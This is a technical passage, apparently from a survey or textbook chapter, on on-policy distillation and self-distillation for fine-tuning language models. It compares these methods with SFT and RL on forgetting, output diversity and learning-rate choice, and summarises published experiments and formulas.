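Self-sampling trains a model on its own text, but it needs a program or a reward model to judge the answers, and each judgement covers a whole answer. If a 500-token solution fails because of one wrong sign, the score doesn't show where the mistake was. In SFT, every token of a demonstration contributes to the loss, but the model trains on text that someone else wrote, which causes exposure bias.

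On-policy distillation avoids both problems. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a teacher model scores every token. This resembles DAgger, but the expert is a language model, which can compute the probability of every token in the answer in a single pass.

### How on-policy distillation works

Agarwal and colleagues studied the method for language models in 2023, in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, gives a simple version:

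1. The student generates answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, based on the prompt and the student's earlier tokens.
3. Each token's score is ln (teacher's probability) − ln (student's probability).
4. An RL update uses these scores as rewards, and the process repeats with new answers.

Suppose the student writes "The capital of France is Lyon". The student gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.01, so the score is ln(0.01 / 0.60), or −4.1. For the word "is", the student's probability is 0.95 and the teacher's is 0.98, so the score is 0.03. The update therefore falls almost entirely on the wrong word. Averaged over the student's samples, the score at each position is −KL(student, teacher), so training minimises the reverse KL.

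Thinking Machines shows a teacher's scores for a student's answer to a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the puzzle as an arithmetic problem. The teacher gave the largest penalties to tokens that began a misleading phrase. It gave the wrong final answer no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

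*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this kind of scoring myopic because it compares the two models' next tokens and ignores how a choice affects the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines tried counting later scores as well and saw no improvement. Scoring one token at a time also lets the software score an answer while the student is generating it and stop early, because, as *Flash-OPD* (2026) points out, a token's score never changes once the text before it is fixed.

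As with self-sampling, the student must already produce good tokens some of the time. Thinking Machines therefore began its maths experiment with SFT on 400,000 prompts, which brought an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised this to 70 per cent. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach the same score. That would have taken about nine times as much computation as distillation if the demonstrations already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them.

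Thinking Machines also cites a comparison by the Qwen team in which RL reached 67.6 per cent on the same test after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent after 1,800. Neither comparison includes the compute used to train the teacher.

### Restoring lost behaviour

The teacher can be an earlier version of the same model and doesn't have to be stronger. Thinking Machines fine-tuned the post-trained Qwen3 8B on its own internal documents. To limit forgetting, it mixed in general chat prompts with answers from the original Qwen3 8B. It then used the original model as the teacher for on-policy distillation on the chat prompts alone.

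| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70–30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The model regained four of the six points it had lost in following instructions. Its knowledge score rose by five points, even though the distillation used no documents. But the experiment started from the model that had fallen to 79 per cent, so it doesn't show whether the method can repair the much larger loss in the second row.

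SFT on the original model's answers, a seemingly simpler repair, can do damage by itself. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on the model's own samples, the IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines suggests that the updates would cancel out on average, but each random batch pushes the model slightly away from where it started. The samples are then off-policy, and the errors build up.

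On-policy distillation from a fixed copy of the model doesn't have this problem. At first the student and teacher assign the same probability to every token, so every score is zero. If the student drifts, training on the scores moves it back toward the teacher. A developer who keeps a copy of the original model can therefore use it as a teacher to restore behavior lost in later fine-tuning, though this will also restore the original's faults.

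### Combining specialists

Developers now use on-policy distillation to merge several specialised models into one. They first train the specialists separately. The student model then answers prompts from every area, and the relevant specialist scores each answer. *MOPD* (2026) describes this as extending the usual method to several teachers.

*Motif 3* (2026) reports using seven specialists, with a general SFT model as the student. Each specialist supplies only the probability of each token the student wrote, and the training uses no other reward. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each. They don't fit on the GPUs together, so the software loads one at a time. The model's developers considered SFT on the teachers' answers but rejected it because of exposure bias. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers merged five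 experts this way because averaging their weights, or applying SFT to one area after another, often improves one area but worsens another.

Some of these teachers are used to teach or preserve an assistant's behaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned from two experts, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered. The experiment with company documents used the same idea.

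### The same model as teacher

A developer who has only demonstrations may have no suitable teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose using the model itself as the teacher, with the demonstration in its prompt. They call this method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT).

The student's prompt contains only the question. The teacher's prompt adds a line introducing the demonstration as an example of a response, the demonstration itself, and an instruction to "answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process". During training, the student generates one answer per prompt, and the teacher only scores that answer's tokens, as in ordinary on-policy distillation.

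Let x be the question, c the demonstration, π the student and π_T the teacher. The loss is

L = KL(student, teacher) = the average of ln [π(y | x) / π_T(y | x, c)] over answers y sampled from the student.

This is the reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that the forward direction, KL(teacher, student), worked better. The student still writes the text, and the software compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position.

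The teacher changes slowly during training. After each update, the software sets

teacher's weights = α × (student's weights) + (1 − α) × (teacher's old weights),

with α between 0.01 and 0.05. At α = 0.02, the original weights still make up about 36 per cent of the teacher after 50 updates. A teacher that never changed gave stable training but worse results, because it didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable, since small random changes in the student immediately altered the scores.

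SDFT depends on an assumption about what a model does with a demonstration. For RL with a KL penalty of strength β, the best next policy is known:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π(y | x) exp [r(y) / β],

where r is the reward. Rearranged, the reward is β ln [π*(y | x) / π(y | x)] plus a constant. With demonstrations alone, neither r nor π* is available. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with the demonstration in its prompt behaves approximately like π*. The reward then becomes ln π(y | x, c) − ln π(y | x), apart from scale, which is the token score from on-policy distillation added up over the answer. SDFT can therefore be seen as RL with a reward inferred from the demonstration.

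The assumption holds only if the teacher's answers are nearly as good as possible and the teacher is about as close to the current model as any equally good policy. In the earlier example with four answers, the ideal teacher would be 0.69 nats from the base, and a teacher that repeated the demonstration word for word would be 3.0 nats away. A real teacher will probably fall in between. If it gave the correct answers probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, it would be 1.2 nats away.

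Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions on tool use, where a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model chooses the right call for a user's request. It solved 42 per cent of the examples without a demonstration and 100 per cent with one. The model could have copied the right call from the demonstration, but they read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the base model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the same demonstrations. These results support the assumption for this model and task, but other models and tasks would need their own checks.

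### What SDFT learned and kept

The main experiments used the same Qwen model. The table gives accuracy on each new task, followed by the average score on six benchmarks of abilities the model already had. The third row is Thinking Machines' recovery method, which applies SFT first and then uses the base model as the teacher. DFT, described earlier, gives less weight to unlikely tokens.

| Method | Science | Tool use | Medicine |
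|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation from the base | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned the most on all three tasks and lost at most one point of earlier ability. When one model learned the three tasks in sequence, SDFT also preserved earlier skills, while SFT lost each skill soon after training moved on to the next task. The researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task, which may have favoured SFT settings that cause a lot of forgetting.

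To test whether the teacher alone explains the gain, they also trained students on answers the teacher had written in advance, using either SFT or a KL loss. Both methods did better than SFT using the original demonstrations, but worse than SDFT. The next section covers a retuned comparison of SFT with SDFT and a controlled study of distillation, both of which bear on these results.

To test how well models learn new facts, the researchers used Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, after the model's training data ended, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. SDFT got 89 per cent of the test questions fully right, compared with 80 per cent for SFT and 91 per cent for a model with the right article in its prompt. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98 per cent and SFT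 80 per cent. The teacher's prompt included both the article and the answer. When it included only the article, the student's score fell from 89 to 75 per cent.

SDFT can also use demonstrations that leave out the reasoning. SFT on short medical answers lowered the accuracy of Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and shortened its answers by almost a third. SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7 per cent and shortened its answers by only about 9 per cent. The teacher still reasons at length when the demonstration contains no reasoning, so the student isn't trained to stop reasoning.

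### Feedback in place of demonstrations

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which needs no demonstrations. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, which is the same model with feedback in its prompt, scores the tokens of that attempt. In programming, the feedback may be an error message with the line where the program failed. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the teacher's prompt includes that solution too.

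In one example, the user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the student writes a correct one. The feedback then says not to include n. With this feedback in its prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the code that sets the upper limit, while the probabilities for the rest barely change. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same reward.

On recent competition problems, SDPO raised Qwen3 8B's score from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, while GRPO reached 41.2. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. SDPO still did better than GRPO when the researchers averaged the scores over each answer, so part of the gain came from the feedback itself. On science and tool-use tasks without written feedback, where the teacher had only successful attempts to use, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. SDPO's answers were also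 less than a third as long as GRPO's on average.

Training on programming lowered the average of four scores on other abilities from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues took this as evidence that SDPO avoids catastrophic forgetting, but the test covered only one new task.

### Why a hint might limit forgetting

In *Learning without Overwriting* (October 2026), Uemura and Suzuki offered a mathematical explanation for why a model might forget less with self-distillation than with SFT. They model reasoning as a path through a graph. Most steps are routine, and the pretrained model can already take them, but a few are difficult. The teacher receives a hint that lists only the difficult steps on a correct path.

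Under these conditions, self-distillation changes the model's choices only at the difficult steps, while SFT changes them at every step of the demonstrated path. If an old task needs a different routine step from the same point, SFT overwrites that step. Uemura and Suzuki prove that self-distillation retains the old tasks and that SFT can lose them. But self-distillation also leaves the model's errors in routine steps uncorrected.

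The proof assumes that related tasks never need different choices at a difficult step. The researchers also trained Qwen3 1.7B on algebra and then on probability. The model lost much of its algebra skill with SFT but kept it with self-distillation. But they had designed the hints to change the teacher at only one wrong step, so the result doesn't show that ordinary hints change it so locally. In SDFT, the teacher's prompt contains the whole demonstration, including its routine wording.

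### A version without generation

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep SDFT's teacher but replace the student's answers with demonstrations. In their method, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), both models process the demonstration token by token, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each position by minimising KL(teacher, student). GCD doesn't need to generate answers, but exposure bias remains because the student trains on the demonstrator's text.

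The table shows average accuracy on tool use and three science tasks.

| Model | Before | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 |

When a smaller Qwen 2.5 model is included, SDFT was less accurate than SFT in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. After training on tool use, SDFT preserved earlier abilities best in three of the four models, while GCD preserved them only slightly better than SFT. On recent news, SDFT scored 6 to 10 per cent, compared with 36 to 48 for SFT and 38 to 46 for GCD. Zhu and colleagues argue that the student's first answers about unfamiliar events are mostly wrong, so the teacher has little useful text to score.

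These results conflict with SDFT's 89 per cent on natural disasters. One likely reason is that the teacher model in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment was given the article as well as the answer. Zhu and colleagues also used the same settings for all three methods, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tuned the settings for each one. The Llama model was worse after SDFT than before, which suggests the settings didn't suit the method. Even so, SDFT seems harder to get working than SFT, and a developer with new facts to teach should try GCD or plain SFT as well.

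### Loss of variety

The demonstration in the teacher's prompt favours answers that resemble it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, a paper at the ICML conference, derive the effect. With a fixed teacher and a KL penalty of strength β, the best student policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp {average of ln [π₀(y | x, c) / π₀(y | x)] / (1 + β)},

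where π₀ is the base model and the average is over demonstrations c.

Suppose the base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20, and the demonstrations on average double the first probability and halve the second. With β = 0, their ratio rises from 2 to 8. RL with a reward for correctness and a KL penalty would ideally leave it at 2. When the demonstrations are the model's own correct answers, common answers are also more likely to serve as demonstrations, so the effect reinforces itself.

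Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on science questions, using the model's own correct answers as demonstrations. They measured accuracy on a single attempt and the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and method | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
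| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation did better with one attempt and worse with 16. In a second task, a small model had to find paths through a graph with several valid routes. Self-distillation taught it the easy routes, and the model failed when the test required others. Varied demonstrations from other models didn't help.

By contrast, Shenfeld and colleagues had reported that SDFT kept its advantage over SFT and the base model with up to 128 attempts. The two findings are compatible, because theirs compares self-distillation with SFT and the other compares it with GRPO. The analysis also leaves out feedback such as error messages, which doesn't favour a particular solution in the same way. Where users need alternatives, or where RL will follow, a developer should measure success over several attempts as well as one.

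### Forgetting over several tasks

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths, science, tool use and programming in sequence, using either SDPO or GRPO. SDPO learned faster at first. With a fixed teacher, it reached 56.4 per cent on competition maths after the first stage, compared with 44.7 for GRPO and 32.7 before training. By the end of the sequence, its maths score had fallen to 34.4 per cent, and its tool-use score was 9.9 per cent, down from 48.9 before training. When the teacher moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at each update, the model's scores collapsed to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

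One cause is a loop between teacher and student. If the student picks up a habit, such as an odd format, a fast-changing teacher soon shares it and gives it high scores. Another is the teacher's preference for particular correct answers. Wang and colleagues prove that this preference moves the model further from the base than necessary for the same success rate. In the example with four answers, a teacher 1.2 nats from the base exceeds the minimum by 0.5 nats. They then rely on the law from *RL's Razor* to predict more forgetting, though the evidence for that law is mixed.

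The study tested SDPO rather than SDFT, so it doesn't overturn Shenfeld's result with three tasks in sequence. SDFT uses demonstrations from outside the model, and Shenfeld compared it with SFT, which usually causes more forgetting than GRPO. But the study does show that sampling from the current model isn't enough to prevent forgetting, because the teacher's target matters too.

Wang and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, they moved the teacher towards the student every ten updates instead of making the equivalent change continuously, which raised the average score after maths training from 65.3 to 71.8 per cent. In the second, they kept half of the weight change from SDPO, and only its largest components. This raised a logic score from 74.5 to 79.4 per cent, close to the original 81.6, but lowered the competition maths score from 56.4 to 50.2. They tested both remedies on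 a single task, so neither has been shown to prevent the collapse over several tasks.

### What self-distillation requires

SDFT and SDPO can't teach a model much if it makes poor use of its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, but four points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter one. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Combining the scores from SDPO and GRPO helped a very small Qwen3 model but slightly hurt larger ones.

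Shenfeld and colleagues also found it difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. A developer can test for such problems before training by putting demonstrations in the prompt and checking whether the model then behaves as intended. If it doesn't, training on its scores won't produce the behaviour.

The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only with the teacher's prompt, such as "Based on the text" when the user supplied none. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this. But a refusal usually depends on those tokens, so a developer who uses SDFT to teach refusals should check that this fix doesn't weaken the refusals.

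SDFT is slower than SFT because it generates answers during training. In Shenfeld's experiments, it used about 2.5 times as much computation and took about four times as long. The difference shrinks if SFT would need a second stage to repair lost abilities. SDFT generates only one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group of them to compare.

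## Deciding between fixed demonstrations and self-generated data

A developer who has demonstrations can train on them directly or use a method that samples new answers from the model during training. Sampling takes extra computation, and most such methods also need a checker or a teacher. The added computation and components are justified only if plain SFT with better settings would do worse.

The argument for self-generated data is that demonstrations from another source train the model to write text it would otherwise rarely produce, and this changes its answers to unrelated prompts. Training on the model's own answers changes it less, so it should preserve more of its earlier abilities.

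Two of the main experiments behind the case for self-generated data may have put SFT at a disadvantage through their choice of learning rate and batch size (the number of demonstrations per update). Chen's comparison of SFT with RL used a fixed recipe for SFT, and the tests of SDFT chose SFT's settings only by accuracy on the new task.

### Rerunning the earlier experiments

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach reran both sets of experiments, then repeated SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Each cell of the table shows the gain on the new task, then the average loss of earlier abilities, in percentage points. A negative loss means those abilities improved. The on-policy method is SDFT for tool use and GRPO, an RL algorithm, for the other tasks.

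| Model and new task | SFT, higher rate | SFT, lower rate | On-policy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tool use | 26.1 / 10.7 | 25.1 / 1.4 | 26.1 / 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

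In tool use, the lower rate gained 1.03 points less than the higher rate but kept 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so the 1.03-point difference is one more wrong answer. A developer who looked only at tool use would still have picked the higher rate, which cut the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 73.3 to 40.1. The lower rate cut it only to 69.9.

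On knowledge questions, the higher rate was worse in both respects, so it was a poor setting. GRPO kept a clear advantage with the small Llama model, which learned more than it did with SFT and lost almost nothing. The reruns also leave out Chen's arithmetic task, because the published demonstrations contain no reasoning. RL had its largest lead on that task, so the reruns may understate its advantage.

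Joshi and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on science and then on tool use, as Shenfeld and colleagues had done. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32, the SFT model scored 64 per cent on tool use but lost most of what it had learned about science. When they reduced the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size to 16 for the tool-use stage alone, the SFT model kept its science and general abilities about as well as the SDFT model did.

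### Tuning both methods

For a fairer comparison, Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT and SDFT by the same rule. They tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, which makes 21 settings for SFT. SDFT had 42, because they also tried two speeds at which its teacher follows the student. Every run lasted two epochs, and they judged it by

utility = gain on the new task − average loss of earlier abilities.

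The nine earlier abilities included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The table shows each method's best setting for Qwen 2.5 7B, again as gain and loss.

| New task | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Law (US bar exam questions) | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

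On science and tool use, the two methods' utilities differed by less than one point. On law, SDFT was ahead by about eight. SFT on law lowered the model's score on competition maths by 19 points, while SDFT lowered it by two. If the developer accepts an average loss of at most three points, the best gain on law is 18.5 points with SDFT and only 7.3 with SFT. (Many of the law questions in the test reword questions from the training data, so these gains partly reflect recall.)

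SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it still needs tuning for retention. Choosing its settings for law by law accuracy alone raised that accuracy by 0.1 points and increased the loss of prior abilities by 3.1 points. Choosing SFT's settings for science by science accuracy alone raised accuracy by 2.2 points and increased the loss by 7.1 points.

Sampling from the model during training, as SDFT does, doesn't reliably protect its safety behaviour, though the averages don't show this. On WildJailbreak, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, the original model scored 21.5 per cent. It scored 18.0 with SFT and 13.4 with SDFT after training on science, 17.6 and 15.8 after tool use, and 10.7 and 11.8 after law. With a 14-billion-parameter model, SFT again scored higher after science and tool use, and SDFT scored slightly higher after law.

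The measured damage also depends on the kind of test. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by an average of 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer, but only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. A developer who checks only multiple-choice scores could miss most of the damage.

SDFT's settings can also distort a comparison with SFT. Zhu and colleagues found SDFT less accurate than SFT, and they tried five or six learning rates for SDFT to rule out a poor choice. They did not vary its other settings, including how quickly the teacher updates, so those could still explain part of the gap.

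### Separating the data from the learning rate

SFT and SDFT differ in who writes the text, and SDFT also has a teacher that scores every possible token. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied one factor at a time. Their main teacher was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that they first trained on each task, and the student was a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The teacher scored answers written by either itself or the student. They trained the student to minimise either the forward KL, KL(teacher, student), or the reverse KL, KL(student, teacher), at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵. They ran each combination for 150 updates on medical questions, science questions and the number game Countdown.

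The student's average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher rate. Both ranges include runs on the student's answers and the teacher's. The source of the answers also made little difference to learning, as the best average accuracy was 72 per cent after training on the student's answers and 73 per cent after training on the teacher's.

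The direction of the KL divergence had a larger effect on learning. The forward KL gave accuracies between 71 and 73 per cent in every combination, while the reverse KL gave anything from 35 to 72. The derivatives with respect to a token's logit help explain this. For the forward KL, the derivative is the student's probability minus the teacher's. For the reverse KL, it is

student's probability × [ln (student's probability / teacher's probability) − KL(student, teacher)].

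Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the better one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The derivative of the forward KL with respect to that token's score is −0.899, which strongly pushes the score up. The derivative of the reverse KL is only −0.009, because it has the student's tiny probability as a factor. A teacher's text can contain many tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so the reverse KL works better on the student's own text.

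In a similar test, however, Shenfeld and colleagues had found that students learned less from answers the teacher had written in advance than from SDFT. Their teacher changed along with the student during training, and answers written in advance can't reflect that. Their model was also much larger than the newer study's students, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

The newer study shows that training on another model's text need not cause severe forgetting, and that training on the student's own text doesn't prevent it at a high learning rate. It doesn't show that ordinary SFT is as good as on-policy distillation, because even on the teacher's text, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, whereas a demonstration supplies a single token at each position.

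On-policy data still had some advantages. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on Countdown games with three numbers and tested them on harder games with four. Students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15 per cent higher than those trained on the teacher's text, with both forward and reverse KL. This advantage didn't reliably last through later RL on four-number games, where some students trained on the teacher's text began with scores near zero and ended with the highest scores.

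In another test, the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish. The student mostly kept answering in English when it trained on its own text with the reverse KL, but switched almost completely to Spanish in the other combinations. This suggests on-policy distillation may be useful when a teacher has habits that the student shouldn't copy. On-policy data with the reverse KL also did best on longer maths solutions, which averaged 622 tokens, though each condition was run only once.

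### Why a lower learning rate helps

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already argued that high learning rates explained many reports of severe forgetting. They trained three models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations with worked reasoning. Each cell gives the MedCalc score, then the average score on general tests such as maths, programming and following instructions.

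| Model | Rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 49.5 / 62.0 | 54.6 / 33.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.8 / 78.4 | 57.8 / 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 / 67.3 | 55.1 / 26.6 |

The lower rate preserved far more of the general abilities in all three models. Gemma scored no worse on MedCalc with it, but the smallest Qwen model scored five points lower, a drop some developers would not accept.

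The high learning rate in this table is half the low rate that preserved abilities in the tool-use rerun. The length of training probably explains much of the difference. With batches of 16, 20 epochs on MedCalc take about 12,600 updates, while two epochs on the tool-use data take about 500. A developer therefore can't simply copy a safe learning rate from another project. Rates can also be too low. When Lin and colleagues trained a programming model on maths, 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best and 5 × 10⁻⁷ limited learning.

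A lower learning rate preserves more of a model's general ability even at the same training loss, so the benefit doesn't come only from the model learning less. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on conversations with an assistant, using a range of rates. Models that reached a given loss at a higher rate scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the base model's.

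The reason seems to be that doubling the step size doubles the change inside the model but less than doubles the improvement on the new task. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by one degree. A step twice as large rotates them by two degrees but lowers the loss by only 0.15, because it partly overshoots. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes either three small steps, which rotate the representations by three degrees in total, or two large ones, which rotate them by four.

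The base model matters as well. Rofin and colleagues roughly measured models' "sharpness" by adding small random changes to their weights and seeing how much the predictions changed. Sharpness rose late in pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate, and sharper models forgot more during fine-tuning. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, forgetting increased suddenly at the point where its developers began to lower the pretraining learning rate. A fine-tuning learning rate that was safe for one model may therefore damage another of the same size. These results come mostly from models with one to three billion parameters, and the study compares training loss rather than the quality of answers to new prompts.

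The choice of data still matters, because it affects how high a rate is safe. Lin and colleagues derive an upper limit on the damage to old abilities:

damage ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where Δ is the improvement on the new task, λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the last term, so the formula doesn't promise that a low enough rate will prevent forgetting. In the same analysis, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of tokens per demonstration that the model finds unlikely. Demonstrations with four times as many unlikely tokens would need steps half as large.

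An experiment on classifying shop products is consistent with this. When the demonstrations contained written reasoning, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ gave a better balance than 5 × 10⁻⁶. When they contained only the label, and so had fewer unlikely tokens, the two rates did about equally well.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* that training on answers written by a language model caused less forgetting than training on the original answers. Leaving the most surprising tokens of the original answers out of the loss worked about as well. Part of the benefit of self-generated data may therefore come from its lack of surprising tokens, which a developer can also achieve with fixed demonstrations by masking those tokens.

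A gentler version of that idea reduces the weight of unlikely tokens. Lin and colleagues multiply each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the token's probability and τ is set from the typical token loss in the batch. With τ = 1, this weight is the same as DFT's, apart from a minimum that keeps it above zero. At the higher learning rate, the method raised the three models' average general score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered their MedCalc score from 55.8 to 54.2. Lowering the learning rate was a more effective remedy, since plain SFT at the lower rate had a general score of 69.2 and a MedCalc score of 53.4.

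Adding a KL penalty with a strength of only 0.001 made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict the gains from stronger penalties, such as the one in Ambient SFT.

### When a low rate isn't enough

Chen and colleagues trained models on the models' own saved answers and found that a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ caused less forgetting than 1 × 10⁻⁴, but the models also learned less, even over ten epochs.

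Batch size may explain why the reruns were more successful. Joshi and colleagues reproduced Chen's forgetting with batches of 128, but most of their runs at low learning rates used batches of 16. With 1,280 demonstrations, ten epochs in batches of 128 give 100 updates, while two epochs in batches of 16 give 160. If Chen's low-rate runs also used batches of 128, they had fewer updates in which to learn the task, despite the extra epochs. At low learning rates, models trained with batches of 16 generally learned the new task at least as well as those trained with larger batches, without forgetting more.

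But the reruns also partly support Chen. A third epoch at a low learning rate helped only slightly and didn't match the best gains from higher rates. On instruction following, the larger Llama model gained 4.4 points less at the lower rate than at the higher one.

In response to questions from Joshi's team, Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the sequence of tasks and clarified the direction of the KL divergence in SDFT. These answers don't address whether the SFT settings were suitable.

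The experiments show that training on fixed demonstrations need not cause severe forgetting. In several of the best-known comparisons, a poorly chosen learning rate accounts for most of the forgetting. On-policy methods remain useful when the task requires large changes to the model, as the legal task did, or when the model must handle harder problems than those it trained on.

### Finding good settings in four runs

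The developer can't identify a harmful setting from the new task alone, and for now has to test earlier abilities directly. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and several measures of how far the weights had moved, and none differed noticeably between runs with and without severe forgetting. They didn't report testing KL divergence from the base model, which predicted forgetting in some earlier experiments, but not reliably.

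Three benchmarks may be enough to choose the settings. For both methods and all three tasks, tests of general knowledge (MMLU), competition maths (MATH) and refusals (WildGuardTest) led to the same choice as all nine categories. The researchers had picked these three because they gave the right choice on the science task, so the results on tool use and law are stronger evidence.

To avoid trying all 21 settings, the developer can search as follows:

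1. List the learning rates in order, and start with the middle one and the smallest batch size.
2. If the average loss of earlier abilities is more than two points, search the lower rates. Otherwise, search the higher ones. Each time, try the middle of the rates that remain, until none are left.
3. Take the run with the highest utility and repeat it with the next larger batch size. If utility improves, search the rates again at that size. If it doesn't, stop.

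The seven rates in the study were 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, all times 10⁻⁵. With invented results, a search might go like this:

| Run | Rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Batch size | Gain | Loss | Utility | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 30.0 | 1.5 | 28.5 | Try higher rates |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 32.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | Try lower rates |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 31.5 | 2.5 | 29.0 | No rates left, so try a larger batch |
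| 4 | 4 | 32 | 30.5 | 2.0 | 28.5 | No improvement, so stop |

The developer would choose run 3, even though its loss is above two points, because that threshold only guides the search. If two points were a strict limit, the developer would choose run 4, which has the highest gain of the runs within that limit.

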